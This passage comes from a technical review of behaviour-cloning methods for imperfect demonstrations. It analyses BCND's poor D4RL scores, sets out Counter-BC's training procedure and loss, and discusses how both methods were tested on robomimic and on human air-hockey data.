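The similarity of BCND's failures is hard to explain by a wrong majority alone. BCND scored 2.2 on all six HalfCheetah datasets and between 2.2 and 2.4 on all the Hopper datasets. If it had learned the most common behaviour, its scores would probably differ between mixed data and mostly random data, because the most common behaviour differs between them. The scores also hardly varied between seeds. Judging by these scores, training probably collapsed to a nearly useless policy, in addition to any effect of the majority. Xu and colleagues do not report such a collapse.

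Xu and colleagues' implementation may have contributed. They found no public code for BCND, so they wrote their own version, with an ensemble of five networks. They do not say how many rounds they used or whether they included the learning-rate correction. Their BCND runs took 7 hours 52 minutes, about nine times as long as BC. Training 25 networks one after another, each for as long as a BC policy, would have taken about 25 times as long as BC, so they may have used fewer rounds, trained each network for less time or run some of them in parallel.

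The comparison shows that this version of BCND can do much worse than plain BC on mostly poor data, but not how much of the gap came from the weighting rule. Running the same code on expert data alone, or on the original 2021 datasets, would have helped separate the two explanations.

### Learning from nearby actions

Counter-BC, the method of Sagheb and Losey, starts from a different idea about human error. It assumes that a demonstrator meant to show a good action and recorded one close to it. The learner may therefore choose an action that nobody demonstrated. Training works as follows:

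1. Scale the actions to a common range and choose a radius Δ, usually between 0.2 and 0.5.
2. For each demonstrated action a, sample a set C(a) of alternative actions within a distance Δ of a.
3. Weight each alternative a′ by the policy's current probability of it, divided by the total probability of the set.
4. Update the policy to reduce the weighted negative log-likelihood of the alternatives, and repeat from step 3.

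Step 3 is a form of own-likelihood weighting, but it compares alternatives to a single demonstrated action instead of comparing demonstrations with each other. The weights within each set add up to 1, so a common demonstration gains no influence over a rare one, which changes what the method converges to.

Sagheb and Losey show that the loss for one demonstration is the sum of an entropy and a KL divergence. The divergence simplifies, which gives

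loss = H(π restricted to C(a)) − log π(C(a))

where π(C(a)) is the total probability that the policy gives to the set. The first term favors a confident choice within the set. The second is the BC loss, with the whole set in place of the single demonstrated action. As Δ goes to zero, the method becomes plain BC.

Sagheb and Losey do not work out what Counter-BC's formula implies when the demonstrated actions form two distant groups. Suppose 60% of the actions in a state are near +0.8 and 40% are near −0.8, with Δ = 0.4. No action is within Δ of both groups, so a flexible policy keeps the 60/40 split, as it does under BC. Counter-BC therefore neither amplifies the more common behaviour nor removes the less common one.

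It can help when experts choose different but similar actions. Suppose good actions at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 each make up 20% of the demonstrations, and a mediocre action at −0.8 makes up 40%. The action 0.5 is within 0.4 of the other two good ones, so the policy can put 60% of its probability there. A robot that takes its most probable action then chooses a good one, whereas BCND would have led it to the mediocre one.

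The same pooling is dangerous when the actions between two good ones are bad. If experts steer around an obstacle at −0.3 or +0.3, driving straight ahead is within Δ of both, and a policy that always drives straight has the lowest possible loss. Sagheb and Losey acknowledge that Counter-BC is unsuitable for tasks that need several distinct behaviours, though they expect it to settle on one of the routes. They also warn that it can do worse than plain BC if Δ is much larger than the demonstrators' errors.

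A mistake shared by every demonstrator remains a problem. If they all steer 0.5 too far to the right and Δ is 0.4, none of the sets contains the correct action. If they all steer 0.3 too far, the sets contain the correct action, but they also contain many others, and the data for that state give no reason to prefer the correct one.

### Counter-BC and BCND on human data

Sagheb and Losey compared the methods on robomimic's can task, with 300 demonstrations from two better, two average and two worse operators. On average, Counter-BC's success rate was 21% higher than plain BC's and 11% higher than BCND's in relative terms, which implies that BCND's was about 9% higher than plain BC's. BCND was the strongest of the four baselines on this task, ahead of a version of BC that used a history of recent states.

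This result is more encouraging for BCND than its D4RL scores. All six operators were trying to do the task properly, and robomimic's multi-operator recordings end in success, even when they are inefficient. The operators' errors may have been scattered enough for the most common action to be a reasonable choice. BCND could still amplify a habit if most operators shared it.

They also recruited 20 people to demonstrate three simulated tasks: crossing an intersection, balancing a pole and driving a racing car. Every method trained on random samples from the participants' pooled data. Counter-BC generally performed best, but it took about five times as long to train as plain BC.

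The same 20 people then taught a real robot arm to play air hockey. Each practised for a few minutes and then controlled the arm with a joystick for two minutes, which gave about 2,400 state-action pairs per person. Some recordings include missed or badly aimed shots. Sagheb and Losey trained each method on 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 pairs, with ten training runs for each amount, and then let the robot play.

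Averaged over all 50 runs, Counter-BC hit the puck more often than BC, BCND and a method that weights states by estimated expertise (p < 0.001 for each). It also needed less time per hit than all three, though the evidence was weakest for the comparison with BCND (p < 0.05). The arm travelled a shorter distance per hit with Counter-BC than with BC or BCND. This distance did not differ significantly between Counter-BC and the expertise-weighted method, whose robots often stayed near their starting position and missed the puck.

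These tests support Counter-BC for small sets of imprecise demonstrations. The largest training set contained 160 seconds of play, about 7% of what the participants had recorded. The 50 runs drew their demonstrations from the same 20 people, so the p-values reflect variation between training runs more than variation between groups of demonstrators. The participants had practised a task whose goal was obvious to all of them, and Sagheb and Losey did not test a dataset in which most people had learned the same bad technique.
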